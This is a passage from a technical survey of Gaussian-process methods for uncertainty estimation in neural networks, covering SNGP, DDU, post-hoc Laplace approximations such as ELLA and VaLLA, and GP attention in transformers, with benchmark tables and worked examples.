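| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP was the best of the single-pass methods on these four tests. It beat the plain softmax on all but CARLA, where the two tied, although Postels and colleagues write that it did so consistently. It did worse than the ensemble on all four tests and worse than dropout sampling on all but CARLA. The ResNet-50 used here was a much weaker classifier than the Wide ResNets above, reaching only 88% to 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 with softmax or SNGP.

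Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the distance constraint on networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on rotated digits. The correlation between the constraint's strength and the quality of the uncertainty was 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU. If these methods worked because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should help both. They suspect it doesn't because Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful enough.

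They left DUE out because they expected it to add little beyond SNGP. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented 19 methods, and DUE is not among them either. DUE's reputation as a classifier therefore rests mostly on its developers' own experiment.

Mucsányi and colleagues included SNGP, temperature scaling, DDU, a Laplace approximation of the last layer, and SNGP's GP layer without spectral normalization. They started each method from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for 50 epochs on ImageNet, tuned its settings on validation data and ran the best settings with five seeds. In predicting which test images the network would misclassify, most methods scored within 0.014 AUROC of the plain network.

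For methods that produce a distribution over predictions, such as SNGP, 14 ways of turning that distribution into one number were tried and the best was kept. This search should have favoured those methods over the plain network, so the near-tie is fairly strong evidence that a GP layer adds little to this task on ImageNet.

### Density on features and variational last layers

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) is simpler than either GP method. Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keep the ordinary softmax layer and train with spectral normalization. After training, they fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, which gives a density over feature space:

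$$p(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class c, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density at h(x) marks x as unfamiliar (epistemic uncertainty), while the softmax entropy measures how ambiguous the label is (aleatoric uncertainty). Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the entropy alone mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. They report that DDU matched a deep ensemble and beat SNGP on several benchmarks with unfamiliar inputs.

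In the table by Postels and colleagues, DDU was the worst method, and on CARLA it was worse than chance. They explain that the density does not depend on the classifier's prediction. If the training set contains many blurry animals that could be cats or dogs, a new blurry animal falls in a dense region and gets a low uncertainty, even though the classifier often mislabels it. SNGP computes its probabilities from both the logits and the variance, so a single number can reflect both ambiguity between classes and distance from the training data.

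That explanation covers wrong predictions on familiar subjects, but in one test DDU also did badly at its intended job of detecting out-of-distribution data. Mucsányi and colleagues used mildly corrupted ImageNet pictures as the out-of-distribution data, and DDU had the lowest AUROC of all methods, 0.675. Those pictures still show familiar objects, so detecting them is a different task from detecting house numbers. The number of features may also matter. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, too few to determine a separate 2,048 × 2,048 covariance for each class.

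The Mahalanobis detector, an older relative of DDU that also fits Gaussians to the features, did best on that test. Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its lead disappeared when they raised the severity by one level.

Variational Bayesian last layers, which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024, put a Gaussian distribution on the weights of an ordinary linear output layer. Training maximises an ELBO. One pass gives the prediction in closed form, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe. The method uses neither the random features of SNGP nor the inducing points of DUE.

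Far from the data, however, a variational last layer limits overconfidence without making the prediction fade to uniform. A logit with mean m⊤h has variance h⊤Sh, where m and S are the mean and covariance of the weights, so its standard deviation grows as fast as its mean when h gets larger. If the weight in the earlier classifier on a line, with logit 2x, has variance 1, the mean-field formula with λ = π/8 gives 84% confidence at x = 1 and 96% at x = 10, where it levels off. At x = 10, the plain softmax gave 99.9999998%, and a GP with an RBF kernel would return to about 50%.

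Gillis and Trappenberg describe variational last layers in their 2026 survey but give them no quality rating. Comparing them with SNGP on the same trained network would show how much the cosine features add.

### Where the methods stood in 2026

By 2026, uncertainty benchmarks regularly included SNGP, but it was no longer a leading method, and DUE appeared mainly in surveys. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP medium to high for both detecting unfamiliar inputs and calibration. They give DUE, grouped with DDU and a related method, a high rating for detection. As evidence, they list the 2022 paper by SNGP's developers and, for DUE's group, the paper that introduced DDU rather than DUE. These ratings therefore rest on the developers' own results, not on new tests.

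They also mention that recent networks are often better calibrated without any correction than the older ones that motivated much of this research. Most of the ECE gains above were measured on Wide ResNets, ResNet-50 and BERT, so the same GP layer may reduce ECE less on a newer network.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) released *probly*, a software library of uncertainty methods, with a benchmark on ImageNet and ResNet-50 averaged over three runs. A single plain network was highly competitive at selective prediction, which measures accuracy on the remaining inputs as the classifier declines more of its most uncertain ones. However, a deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images of textures and wildlife from other datasets. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, the GP layer's advantage was also largest when the images from other datasets were very different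 from the training set.

A method's rank also depends on the benchmark's task. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared 14 methods from that library, including SNGP, DDU and a last-layer Laplace approximation. They used images that many people had labelled, such as those in CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The spread of these labels approximates the true label probabilities, so they could compute the regret, which is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best possible one. For example, if 90% of people label an image "cat" and the model gives "cat" 55%, the regret is 0.29 nats.

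On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking at identifying high regret had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking at selective prediction, but only 0.18 with their ranking at detecting similar foreign images and 0.04 for very different ones. The rankings were stable across seeds, so noise does not explain the disagreement. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score for detecting foreign data is the ratio of the two input densities, which does not depend on the labels. A high AUROC on SVHN is therefore poor evidence that a GP layer's uncertainty identifies the familiar images it will misclassify.

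The same studies differ on whether current methods can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues split the predictive entropy of 12 methods, including SNGP, into these two parts. On ImageNet, the parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 in every method, which they took as evidence that the split fails. They estimated that the data could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

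Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true parts can also be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, where they could measure both, the correlation was 0.87 because the networks made most of their errors on images that people also found ambiguous. On two of their datasets where the true risk and the regret differed, combining a method's two estimates closed only 4% and 9% of the gap left by its better single estimate.

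## Gaussian processes added after training

SNGP and DUE both require changes to training, which is a drawback for anyone who already has a good network. Another option is to attach a GP to a trained network. The network's output serves as the GP's mean, so accuracy hardly changes, and the GP only supplies the variance. The GP's kernel comes from the network's gradients or, in a smaller version, from its last-layer features.

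### A trained network as a linear model

Let θ̂ be the P trained weights, and let J(x) be the K × P matrix of derivatives of the K outputs with respect to them. Near θ̂ the network is approximately

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

This is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. With an independent Gaussian prior of precision τ on each weight, it is a GP with kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/τ. The product J(x)J(x′)ᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. The Laplace approximation then gives the variance

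$$v(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^N J(x_i)^\top \Lambda_i J(x_i)$$

where Λ_i is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For two classes it is p(1 − p), the same weight as in SNGP's precision matrix.

*Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) expresses Gaussian approximations to a network's weight posterior as GP regression. The standard curvature formula already assumes a linearised network, so *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2021) argues for using that network for prediction too. This resolves the underfitting previously seen with the Laplace approximation.

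The smaller version treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The derivatives are then the final features h(x), and the kernel is h(x)ᵀh(x′). For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w·max(0, ux + b), finishes training at w = 2, u = 1 and b = 0. For positive x, the derivatives with respect to w, u and b are x, 2x and 2, so with τ = 1 the full kernel is 5xx′ + 4 and the last-layer kernel is xx′. After one noise-free measurement at x = 1, the last-layer variance is zero everywhere, because the measurement determines the only uncertain weight. The full kernel's variance for positive x is 20(x − 1)²/9, which is about 8.9 at x = 3.

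Real last layers have hundreds or thousands of weights, so the gap is smaller, but the full kernel is much harder to compute. The exact calculation inverts either a P × P matrix or one with NK rows. For CIFAR-10, NK is 500,000, so the second matrix takes up a terabyte at four bytes per entry. Practitioners usually keep only the diagonal of the P × P matrix, or one block per layer in a compressed form called a Kronecker factorisation.

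### ELLA

Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, instead look for D features whose inner product approximates the tangent kernel. They rejected random features because a faithful approximation usually needs many of them, and here every feature takes a derivative through the whole network. They chose the Nyström method, which estimates a kernel's main directions from a sample of the data. Their algorithm, ELLA,

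1. draws M random pairs of a training image and a class, and computes the gradient $g_m$ of that class's logit with respect to all the weights,
2. finds the D largest eigenvalues λ_j, with eigenvectors u_j, of the M × M matrix of inner products between these gradients,
3. combines the gradients into D directions in weight space, $v_j = \lambda_j^{-1/2}\sum_m u_{jm}\, g_m$,
4. takes as features φ_j(x) = J(x)v_j, the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v_j, and
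5. builds and inverts a D × D precision matrix in one pass over the training data.

The usual settings are M = 2,000 and D = 20. Forward-mode differentiation computes φ_j(x) alongside the ordinary output, so each prediction takes about 20 forward passes. The program also stores 20 vectors the size of the network.

Deng and colleagues prove a bound on the error in Σ, but it contains a term equal to the prior variance 1/τ, which does not shrink as M grows. The exact and approximate covariances both lie between zero and 1/τ, so they can never differ by more than 1/τ, and the bound adds no information. Direct measurements are more useful, and they show that the error in the variance fell as M and D grew. These measurements used 2,000 handwritten digits and a network with 29,034 weights, about the largest size for which an exact reference could be computed.

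ELLA can also underestimate variance. It drops the part of each gradient that lies outside the span of the 20 directions, just as the subset of regressors drops the residual variance. When Deng and colleagues fitted ELLA to growing subsets of CIFAR-10, the test NLL fell and then rose, and a last-layer Laplace approximation behaved the same way. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the data, and they stop adding training images once the validation NLL starts to rise.

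### VaLLA and fixed-mean GPs

Inducing points can approximate the tangent kernel too. An ordinary sparse GP would replace the network's output with a mean built from M function values, which could lose accuracy. VaLLA (variational linearised Laplace approximation, 2024) avoids this by using separate inducing points for the mean and the variance. In principle, enough points for the mean could reproduce the network's output as closely as one likes, so VaLLA skips that step and uses the output itself. The variance for a single output is

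$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_Z(x)^\top\left(A^{-1} + K_{ZZ}\right)^{-1}k_Z(x)$$

For Gaussian noise the best matrix A has a closed form, and it gives the same variance as Titsias's method.

However, fixing the mean breaks the ELBO as a way of choosing the prior variance. For regression, the part of the ELBO that depends on one data point is

$$-\frac{(y_i - f(x_i;\hat\theta))^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{v(x_i)}{2\sigma^2}$$

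In an ordinary GP, shrinking the prior variance would worsen the fit measured by the first term. Here the first term is constant, so the ELBO is highest when the prior variance is zero. VaLLA instead maximises the log of the average likelihood, which for regression is the log density of y_i under a Gaussian with variance σ² + v(x_i). Some extra variance raises this objective wherever the network's squared error exceeds σ². Maximising it can also overfit, so VaLLA needs early stopping on validation data.

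VaLLA's developers used the same pretrained networks as Deng and colleagues, and its results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.4% | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| All weights, diagonal | 92.9% | 0.843 | 0.480 |
| All weights, Kronecker | 89.8% | 1.174 | 0.579 |
| Last layer only | 94.4% | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| ELLA | 94.4% | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| VaLLA, 100 inducing points | 94.4% | 0.183 | 0.009 |

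Deng and colleagues could not explain why the diagonal and Kronecker versions failed. ELLA and VaLLA perform similarly and better than the last-layer method, but both used validation data to decide when to stop, whereas the last-layer method set its prior from the marginal likelihood. Some of the gap may therefore come from tuning the size of the variance. The plain network also had no temperature scaling.

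VaLLA needs the gradients of the outputs at each new input and at every inducing point, which made it infeasible on ImageNet. Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning*, drop the tangent kernel. With a universal kernel, which can approximate any continuous function, the mean of a sparse GP can be set to the network's output, so their method fits only the variance and needs only the network's outputs. The computation per training step does not depend on N, and they report that the method scales to ImageNet and improves on earlier post-hoc methods.

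### Whether the last layer is enough

The full kernel may not be worth this effort. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the last-layer kernel theoretically and experimentally.

The theory uses the free energy, which is the negative log marginal likelihood, so lower is better. It covers networks with random weights, in the limit where N and the layer widths grow in fixed proportion. Random matrix theory gives the limiting free energy per data point, which can't fall below (1 + ln 2π)/2, or about 1.42. Both kernels reach this minimum when the network is much wider than N, given the right regularisation.

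The theory assumes that the targets are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the minimum, 1.42, is the entropy of that distribution. A kernel therefore does best if it treats function values at different inputs as unrelated, and a very wide random network does this when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The theory measures whether a kernel is flexible enough to account for arbitrary targets.

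When N is much larger than the width, only the full kernel can reach the minimum. The last layer has d features, so it can account for at most d of the N directions in the targets and leaves the rest as noise. The last layer's free energy therefore goes to infinity as the assumed noise shrinks to zero. This regime is common. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, about 626 per feature.

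Wilson and colleagues argue that this disadvantage disappears with training. In small networks trained on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several regression datasets, the last-layer kernel ended with the lower free energy. But the trained network is now the GP's mean, so the errors left to explain are close to zero. The free energy is then mostly the log-determinant, which favours the kernel with less variance. The ELBO fails for VaLLA for a similar reason, so a lower free energy here is weak evidence of better uncertainty, and the experiments are more informative.

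The same procedure draws samples from both models. Each sample starts from random weights around the trained ones, and gradient descent then fits the linearised model to the data. The weights reach the same values every time in directions that the data determine, and keep their random starting values in the others. The spread across samples gives the uncertainty. Some spread remains even with more data points than last-layer weights, which could otherwise determine every direction, because trained features have many directions with tiny singular values, and stopping gradient descent early leaves the weights in those directions close to their starting values.

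On nine regression datasets, the last layer had the lower NLL on seven, mostly by less than the spread between runs. The clearest gap was on song release years, 0.397 against 0.646. For image classifiers they used the variance of the top class probability as the score. The AUROCs below measure how well it separates correct predictions from mistakes, and correct predictions from unfamiliar images:

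| ResNet-50 trained on | Full kernel | Last layer | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes** | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.783 |
| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.847 |
| ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | not run |
| **Unfamiliar images** | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
| SVHN | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet | 0.796 | 0.773 | not run |

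On CIFAR-10, sampling took 34 seconds for the last layer and 7 minutes 36 seconds for the full kernel, while the ensemble took about 48 hours. On ImageNet, the last layer used 15 gigabytes of memory and the full kernel used 66. Wilson and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews. The AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.842 ± 0.015 with the full kernel and 0.823 ± 0.025 with the last layer, which took a tenth of the time.

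A last-layer kernel does about as well as the full kernel at finding mistakes, but the result is less clear for unfamiliar inputs. Across eight image tasks, including four on smaller networks, the full kernel was ahead on six, once by a negligible margin, and these results have no error bars. With mutual information as the score, the ensemble beat both kernels on all three datasets for which the table reports ensemble results. Both kernels describe functions close to one trained solution, while ensemble members reach different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this diversity the source of the strongest uncertainty estimates.

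Wilson and colleagues cite two criticisms of last-layer features. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) say that these features miss uncertainty from earlier layers and propose a richer set drawn from the full gradients. Watson and colleagues (2021) argue that last-layer features can overfit and so limit the uncertainty.

Feature collapse is one reason to expect a difference. The derivative with respect to a weight in an earlier layer is the activation feeding into that weight times a signal passed back from the output. Two inputs with the same final features but different earlier activations generally have different gradients, so the full kernel can tell them apart but the last-layer kernel can't.

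The VaLLA paper reports a gap in that direction for a small network trained on clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on detecting handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.874 for the plain network, 0.882 for the last-layer method and 0.933 for VaLLA with 200 inducing points. The score was the entropy of the prediction, which a small variance hardly changes. A last-layer prior that was too narrow would therefore give nearly the plain network's result, so this test doesn't settle whether the last layer's variance lacks information or was only too small.

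### Why a last-layer variance is not a distance

A last-layer GP has variance h(x)ᵀΣh(x), where Σ now covers only the last layer's weights. This variance depends on the direction and size of h(x), not on how far h(x) is from the training features. If every feature is zero for an image far from the training data, its variance is zero unless the layer has a bias term. An RBF layer would give that image close to the full prior variance.

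The kernel also has rank at most d, so once the data determine all d directions, the variance at any given h(x) shrinks roughly as 1/N. This is the same variance starvation that occurs with random Fourier features, except that the features here come from the network.

Wilson and colleagues describe both of their kernels as distance aware, based on two problems with two-dimensional inputs. In both problems, the variance rose away from the training clusters, much as SNGP's did. They used a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, extended the variance maps only one unit beyond the range of the data, and chose the scale of the prior to make the pattern visible. The maps show that a last-layer variance can behave like a distance on a small problem, but the formula doesn't guarantee this for an image classifier.

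Keeping the network's output as the mean causes a separate problem, because the logits of a ReLU network keep growing far from the data. Take the classifier on a line from earlier, with logit 2x, and apply the mean-field formula with λ = π/8:

| Variance of the logit | Confidence at x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain softmax) | 88% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 (RBF kernel, far from the data) | 84% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
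| x² (last layer) | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| x³ | 84% | 73% | 58% |

Far from the training data, a ReLU network's logits can keep growing, while the variance of a GP with an RBF kernel stays bounded. Adding such a GP without changing the network's mean prediction therefore reduces overconfidence less than a Bayesian last layer does. SNGP avoids the problem because its cosine features keep the logits bounded. For a network that has already been trained, one solution is to add a GP equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance from the training data, so confidence falls towards 50%.

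### Nearest neighbours at several layers

*Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) addresses feature collapse without retraining the network. Its deep Vecchia ensemble fits separate GPs to the outputs of several hidden layers. If two inputs have the same final features but differ at an earlier layer, the GP on that layer can still detect that one of them is unfamiliar.

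The Vecchia approximation makes these GPs practical for large datasets. Any joint density can be written as a product of conditional densities, one for each observation given all the previous ones. Vecchia's method conditions each observation on only the m nearest previous ones, so the computation grows as Nm³ instead of N³. With a million points and m = 100, that is about 10¹² operations instead of 10¹⁸. The neighbours change with the input, so the method does not need a fixed set of points that covers the whole feature space, as inducing-point methods do.

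In exchange, the method has to store the training features of every layer it uses and search them at each prediction. Jimenez and Katzfuss, who target regression, describe this overhead as low. For images, distances in early layers may also resemble distances between pixels, which are a poor guide to what an image shows.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) propose GAPA, which stores the network's activations on the training data, summarises them with inducing points, and conditions each prediction on a few of the nearest inducing points. It carries the uncertainty through the network in a single pass, without sampling or backpropagation. They report that it matches or beats strong post-hoc methods on regression, classification, image segmentation and language modelling.

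### Comparison with jointly trained layers

The post-hoc methods save training but differ widely in what they add to each prediction:

| Method | Change to training | Added storage | Added work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | New output layer, spectral normalization | 1.7 million numbers on CIFAR-10 | Very little |
| Last layer, ten samples | None | Ten output layers | Very little |
| ELLA | None | 20 copies of the network | About 20 forward passes |
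| VaLLA | None | Inducing points and an M × M matrix | Gradients at the input and the inducing points |
| Deep Vecchia ensemble | None | Training features from several layers | Neighbour search at each layer |
| Deep ensemble of ten | Ten training runs | Nine more networks | Nine more forward passes |

ELLA therefore takes more computation at prediction time than an ensemble of ten, and its advantage is in training. A last-layer method is the only post-hoc option in the table with computational requirements close to SNGP's.

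On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ELLA cut the ECE from 0.037 to 0.018 and the NLL from 0.962 to 0.948. SNGP cut the ECE by the same amount on this task and the NLL by slightly less. The plain networks differ between the two comparisons, so only the improvements are comparable. On a vision transformer, ELLA cut the ECE from 0.039 to 0.022, and its accuracy was 81.6%, against 81.5% for the plain network.

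Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues trained SNGP on the image datasets they used. Mucsányi and colleagues included SNGP and a last-layer Laplace approximation in their ImageNet benchmark, where most methods predicted mistakes about as well as the plain network. For that task, there is little evidence that training the GP jointly with the network is worth the extra effort. The case for joint training is stronger for inputs far from the training data, where SNGP's bounded logits and spectral normalization address problems that a last-layer variance does not fix.

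## Gaussian process layers inside transformers

The GP layers described so far are at the output of a network, but in a transformer, a GP can also replace the attention step inside every layer. A transformer splits its input into a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces or image patches, and computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. For each token, an attention layer averages the values of all the tokens, weighted by how well their keys match that token's query.

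### Attention as regression on the current sequence

Suppose a sequence has T tokens. Treat the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations at those inputs and each query q as a test input. For one coordinate v of the values, GP regression gives

$$\mu(q) = k_q^\top (K_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} v, \qquad v(q) = k(q,q) - k_q^\top (K_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_q$$

Here $K_{KK}$ holds the kernel values among the T keys, and $k_q$ holds those between the query and each key. The mean replaces the ordinary attention output, while the variance has no counterpart in ordinary attention. During a forward pass, the layer samples each token's output from this Gaussian and passes the sample to the next layer. The spread of the final predictions over several passes measures the model's uncertainty.

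The GPs in SNGP and DUE condition on the training set, while this one conditions on the other tokens of the same input, so its variance has a different meaning. If queries and keys are identical, each token also matches its own key exactly. With an amplitude of 1 and σ² = 0.1, a token unlike all the others has variance 0.09, and a token that occurs ten times has variance 0.01. A strange text that repeats itself can therefore get a lower variance than a familiar, varied one. The rest of the network may learn to turn this variance into a useful uncertainty estimate, but the formula doesn't make predictions less certain far from the training data.

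### From cubic to linear time

For every input, the exact formulas require factorising a T × T matrix in each of the attention heads that every layer runs in parallel, where T is the number of tokens. Each factorisation takes on the order of T³ operations, and T³ is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 4,096 tokens.

Chen and Li introduced sparse GP attention in 2023. They replaced the usual query-key similarity with a valid kernel and placed a sparse variational GP over the outputs. This GP has one inducing point per token, so the method still takes time cubic in the number of tokens, T. Their decoupled version uses different inducing points for the mean and the variance, which reduces the time to order T². On their text, image and graph tasks, it had competitive accuracy and improved calibration.

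Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, use D random cosines and sines per head instead, in a method called RFF-GPA. Let Φ be the T × D matrix of the keys' features, so that $K_{KK}$ becomes ΦΦᵀ. The Woodbury identity rewrites the inverse as

$$C^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(I - \Phi B^{-1}\Phi^\top\right), \qquad C = \Phi\Phi^\top + \sigma^2 I, \quad B = \Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma^2 I$$

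The only matrix left to invert is B, which is D × D, and the time is of order TD² for a fixed D. Substituting this into the formulas gives the same Bayesian linear regression as before, with the keys as the training inputs. The variance becomes

$$v(q) = \sigma^2\,\phi(q)^\top B^{-1}\phi(q)$$

Variance starvation comes back too, and the length of the sequence now plays the role of the size of the dataset. Mahfoozi and colleagues used 64 features per head in their accuracy tests. If the keys excite all 64 directions equally and σ² is 0.1, the variance of a token unlike the others is:

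| Tokens in the sequence | Exact GP | 64 random features |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.09 | 0.024 |
| 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.0016 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.00006 |

Keys in a trained network probably vary much more along some directions than others, which would slow this down. But linear time depends on keeping the number of random features, D, fixed, so the two can't be separated entirely.

### Learning the frequencies

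RFF-GPA learns the distribution of its random frequencies, a Gaussian with mean m and diagonal covariance S. For two inputs that differ by Δ, the resulting kernel is

$$k(\Delta) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top S\,\Delta\right)\cos(m^\top\Delta)$$

which is an RBF kernel when m is zero and S is the same in every direction. Otherwise the kernel can be negative, and a token can subtract another token's value.

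Training draws a set of frequencies and one sample of the attention outputs, computes the log probability of the correct labels, and updates m, S, σ² and the network by gradient ascent. Mahfoozi and colleagues call this objective an ELBO. Its usual KL term is zero because they assume the approximate posterior over frequencies is the same as the prior. They first tried a more flexible posterior, but it mostly collapsed to the prior and made training less stable.

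Without that term, little in the objective keeps the uncertainty from shrinking. If noise in the attention outputs hurts the fit to the training labels, the network can reduce the variance by learning a smaller σ². A similar problem arose in VaLLA, where the ELBO pushed the prior variance to zero.

### Separating queries from keys

A kernel has to give the same value for two tokens in either order. To guarantee this, GP attention usually computes queries and keys with the same weight matrix. Ordinary transformers use separate matrices for queries and keys, so a pronoun can attend strongly to a noun without the noun attending strongly to the pronoun.

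Bui and colleagues removed this restriction in 2024 with a pair of correlated GPs, one for queries and one for keys, both derived from a shared latent GP. Mahfoozi and colleagues built a random-feature version, RFF-CGP. With O for the inputs of the latent GP, its mean is

$$K_{QO}(K_{OO} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,K_{OK}(K_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}v$$

Read from the right, this is two regressions in a row. The model first predicts the latent function at O from the values at the keys, and then predicts the outputs at the queries from the latent function. The Woodbury identity turns both inverses into D × D ones. The variance covers only the second regression:

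$$v(q) = \sigma^2\,\phi(q)^\top(\Phi_O^\top\Phi_O + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\phi(q)$$

The keys don't appear in the variance formula, so a query that matches no key can have a low variance if it lies close to the latent inputs.

*Self-Attention Through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen et al., 2024, a different group from Chen and Li) computes the singular vectors of the asymmetric attention matrix. The left and right vectors define a pair of sparse GPs. Their posteriors require inverting a diagonal matrix of singular values, which takes almost no time.

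### Accuracy and calibration of GP attention

Mahfoozi and colleagues tested their two methods on three image and three text classification tasks. All the models were small transformers with five layers, 128-dimensional token vectors and four heads, or about half a million weights for the image models if one counts the matrices. The means over five runs on one image task and one text task, film-review sentiment (SST-2), were:

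| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | ECE | SST-2 accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 71.5% | 0.837 | 0.065 | 77.5% | 0.599 | 0.135 |
| Plain, temperature-scaled | 71.5% | 0.814 | 0.062 | 77.5% | 0.555 | 0.127 |
| Dropout sampling | 71.3% | 0.819 | 0.064 | 78.1% | 0.535 | 0.107 |
| SNGP output layer | 72.7% | 0.807 | 0.063 | 78.9% | 0.641 | 0.132 |
| Sparse GP attention | 66.5% | 0.948 | 0.025 | 78.5% | 0.592 | 0.127 |
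| RFF-GPA | 75.9% | 0.713 | 0.046 | 78.9% | 0.546 | 0.105 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7% | 0.802 | 0.066 | 79.0% | 0.532 | 0.101 |

RFF-GPA had the best accuracy and NLL on all three image tasks. Sparse GP attention had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was nine points lower and its NLL was the worst in the table.

The differences are smaller on text. On SST-2, dropout sampling nearly matched both random-feature methods, and the gaps are well within the spread between runs. On 20 Newsgroups, a topic classification task, the temperature-scaled plain transformer had the best NLL, 1.224 against 1.316 for RFF-GPA and 1.643 for RFF-CGP. RFF-CGP clearly had the best NLL on Hyperpartisan, a small dataset of news articles (0.415 against 0.538 for the plain transformer).

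It's hard to say how much of the image result comes from uncertainty. RFF-GPA also changes the attention function, and its random draws regularise the network. Mahfoozi and colleagues trained that network for hundreds of epochs without weight decay or much data augmentation. They don't report a run with the same attention and the variance set to zero, which would separate these effects.

They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on corrupted images, using 19 types of corruption at five severity levels. RFF-GPA had the best accuracy and NLL at every level. At the highest level, its ECE was 0.160, against 0.161 for sparse GP attention, 0.207 for SNGP and 0.209 for the plain transformer. They left out temperature scaling and dropout, which they had included in the comparison on clean images. RFF-CGP was 2.2 points more accurate than the plain transformer on clean images but 1.3 to 2.1 points less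 accurate at every level of corruption.

The variance depends on how much the tokens of one image resemble each other, so the type of corruption should affect it. Added noise makes patches less alike and should raise the variance. Fog and blur make patches more alike and could lower it, even though they also make the image harder to classify. The published scores are averages over all 19 corruption types, so they can't confirm this. Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of the 256 patches of a bird photograph, and the variance rose mainly around those patches. That fits the explanation, but the noisy patches also differed from the training data, which could have raised the variance instead.

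### Run time and memory

Mahfoozi and colleagues timed training steps for a single attention layer on random inputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens, using one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The time per step grew linearly with the number of tokens for both random-feature methods and quadratically for ordinary attention. Sparse GP attention slowed down sharply above about 500 tokens and ran out of memory beyond 1,024. The sparse version of correlated GP attention ran out of memory beyond 512. The curves for these two methods at greater lengths are extrapolations.

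The timing runs make the random-feature methods look faster than the models used in the accuracy tests. They used 32 features per head instead of 64, and doubling the number of features D multiplies the TD² term by four. Each timed training step also used one random draw, while the accuracy and calibration scores average ten draws for each input. Mahfoozi and colleagues describe the uncertainty as coming from a single forward pass, but each draw changes what the later layers receive, so ten draws take about ten passes. A deep ensemble of ten needs the same number of passes, plus ten training runs.

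### Generating text

All of these tasks are classification, where every token can condition on the whole input. A language model generating text can condition only on earlier tokens, so each position needs its own posterior. Random features suit this well because ΦᵀΦ is a sum over tokens. Each new token adds one term, and updating the posterior takes O(D²) time. With 64 features, the matrix has 4,096 entries per head regardless of text length.

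Getting good uncertainty estimates is harder. The starvation table shows that the variance can shrink simply because the text gets longer, so a model might seem more certain late in a document regardless of the content. Noise in early tokens would also affect everything the model writes after them. Mahfoozi and colleagues did not test generation or large pretrained models, and their only test on shifted data used images. The available evidence on unfamiliar text comes from models with GPs at the output instead.

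### SIKA-GP

Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, propose a GP output layer that can use many inducing points at little extra computation. A grid in a high-dimensional feature space needs far too many points, so they use an additive GP, which gives each of the d network features its own one-dimensional function and adds the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j\big(h_j(x)\big)$$

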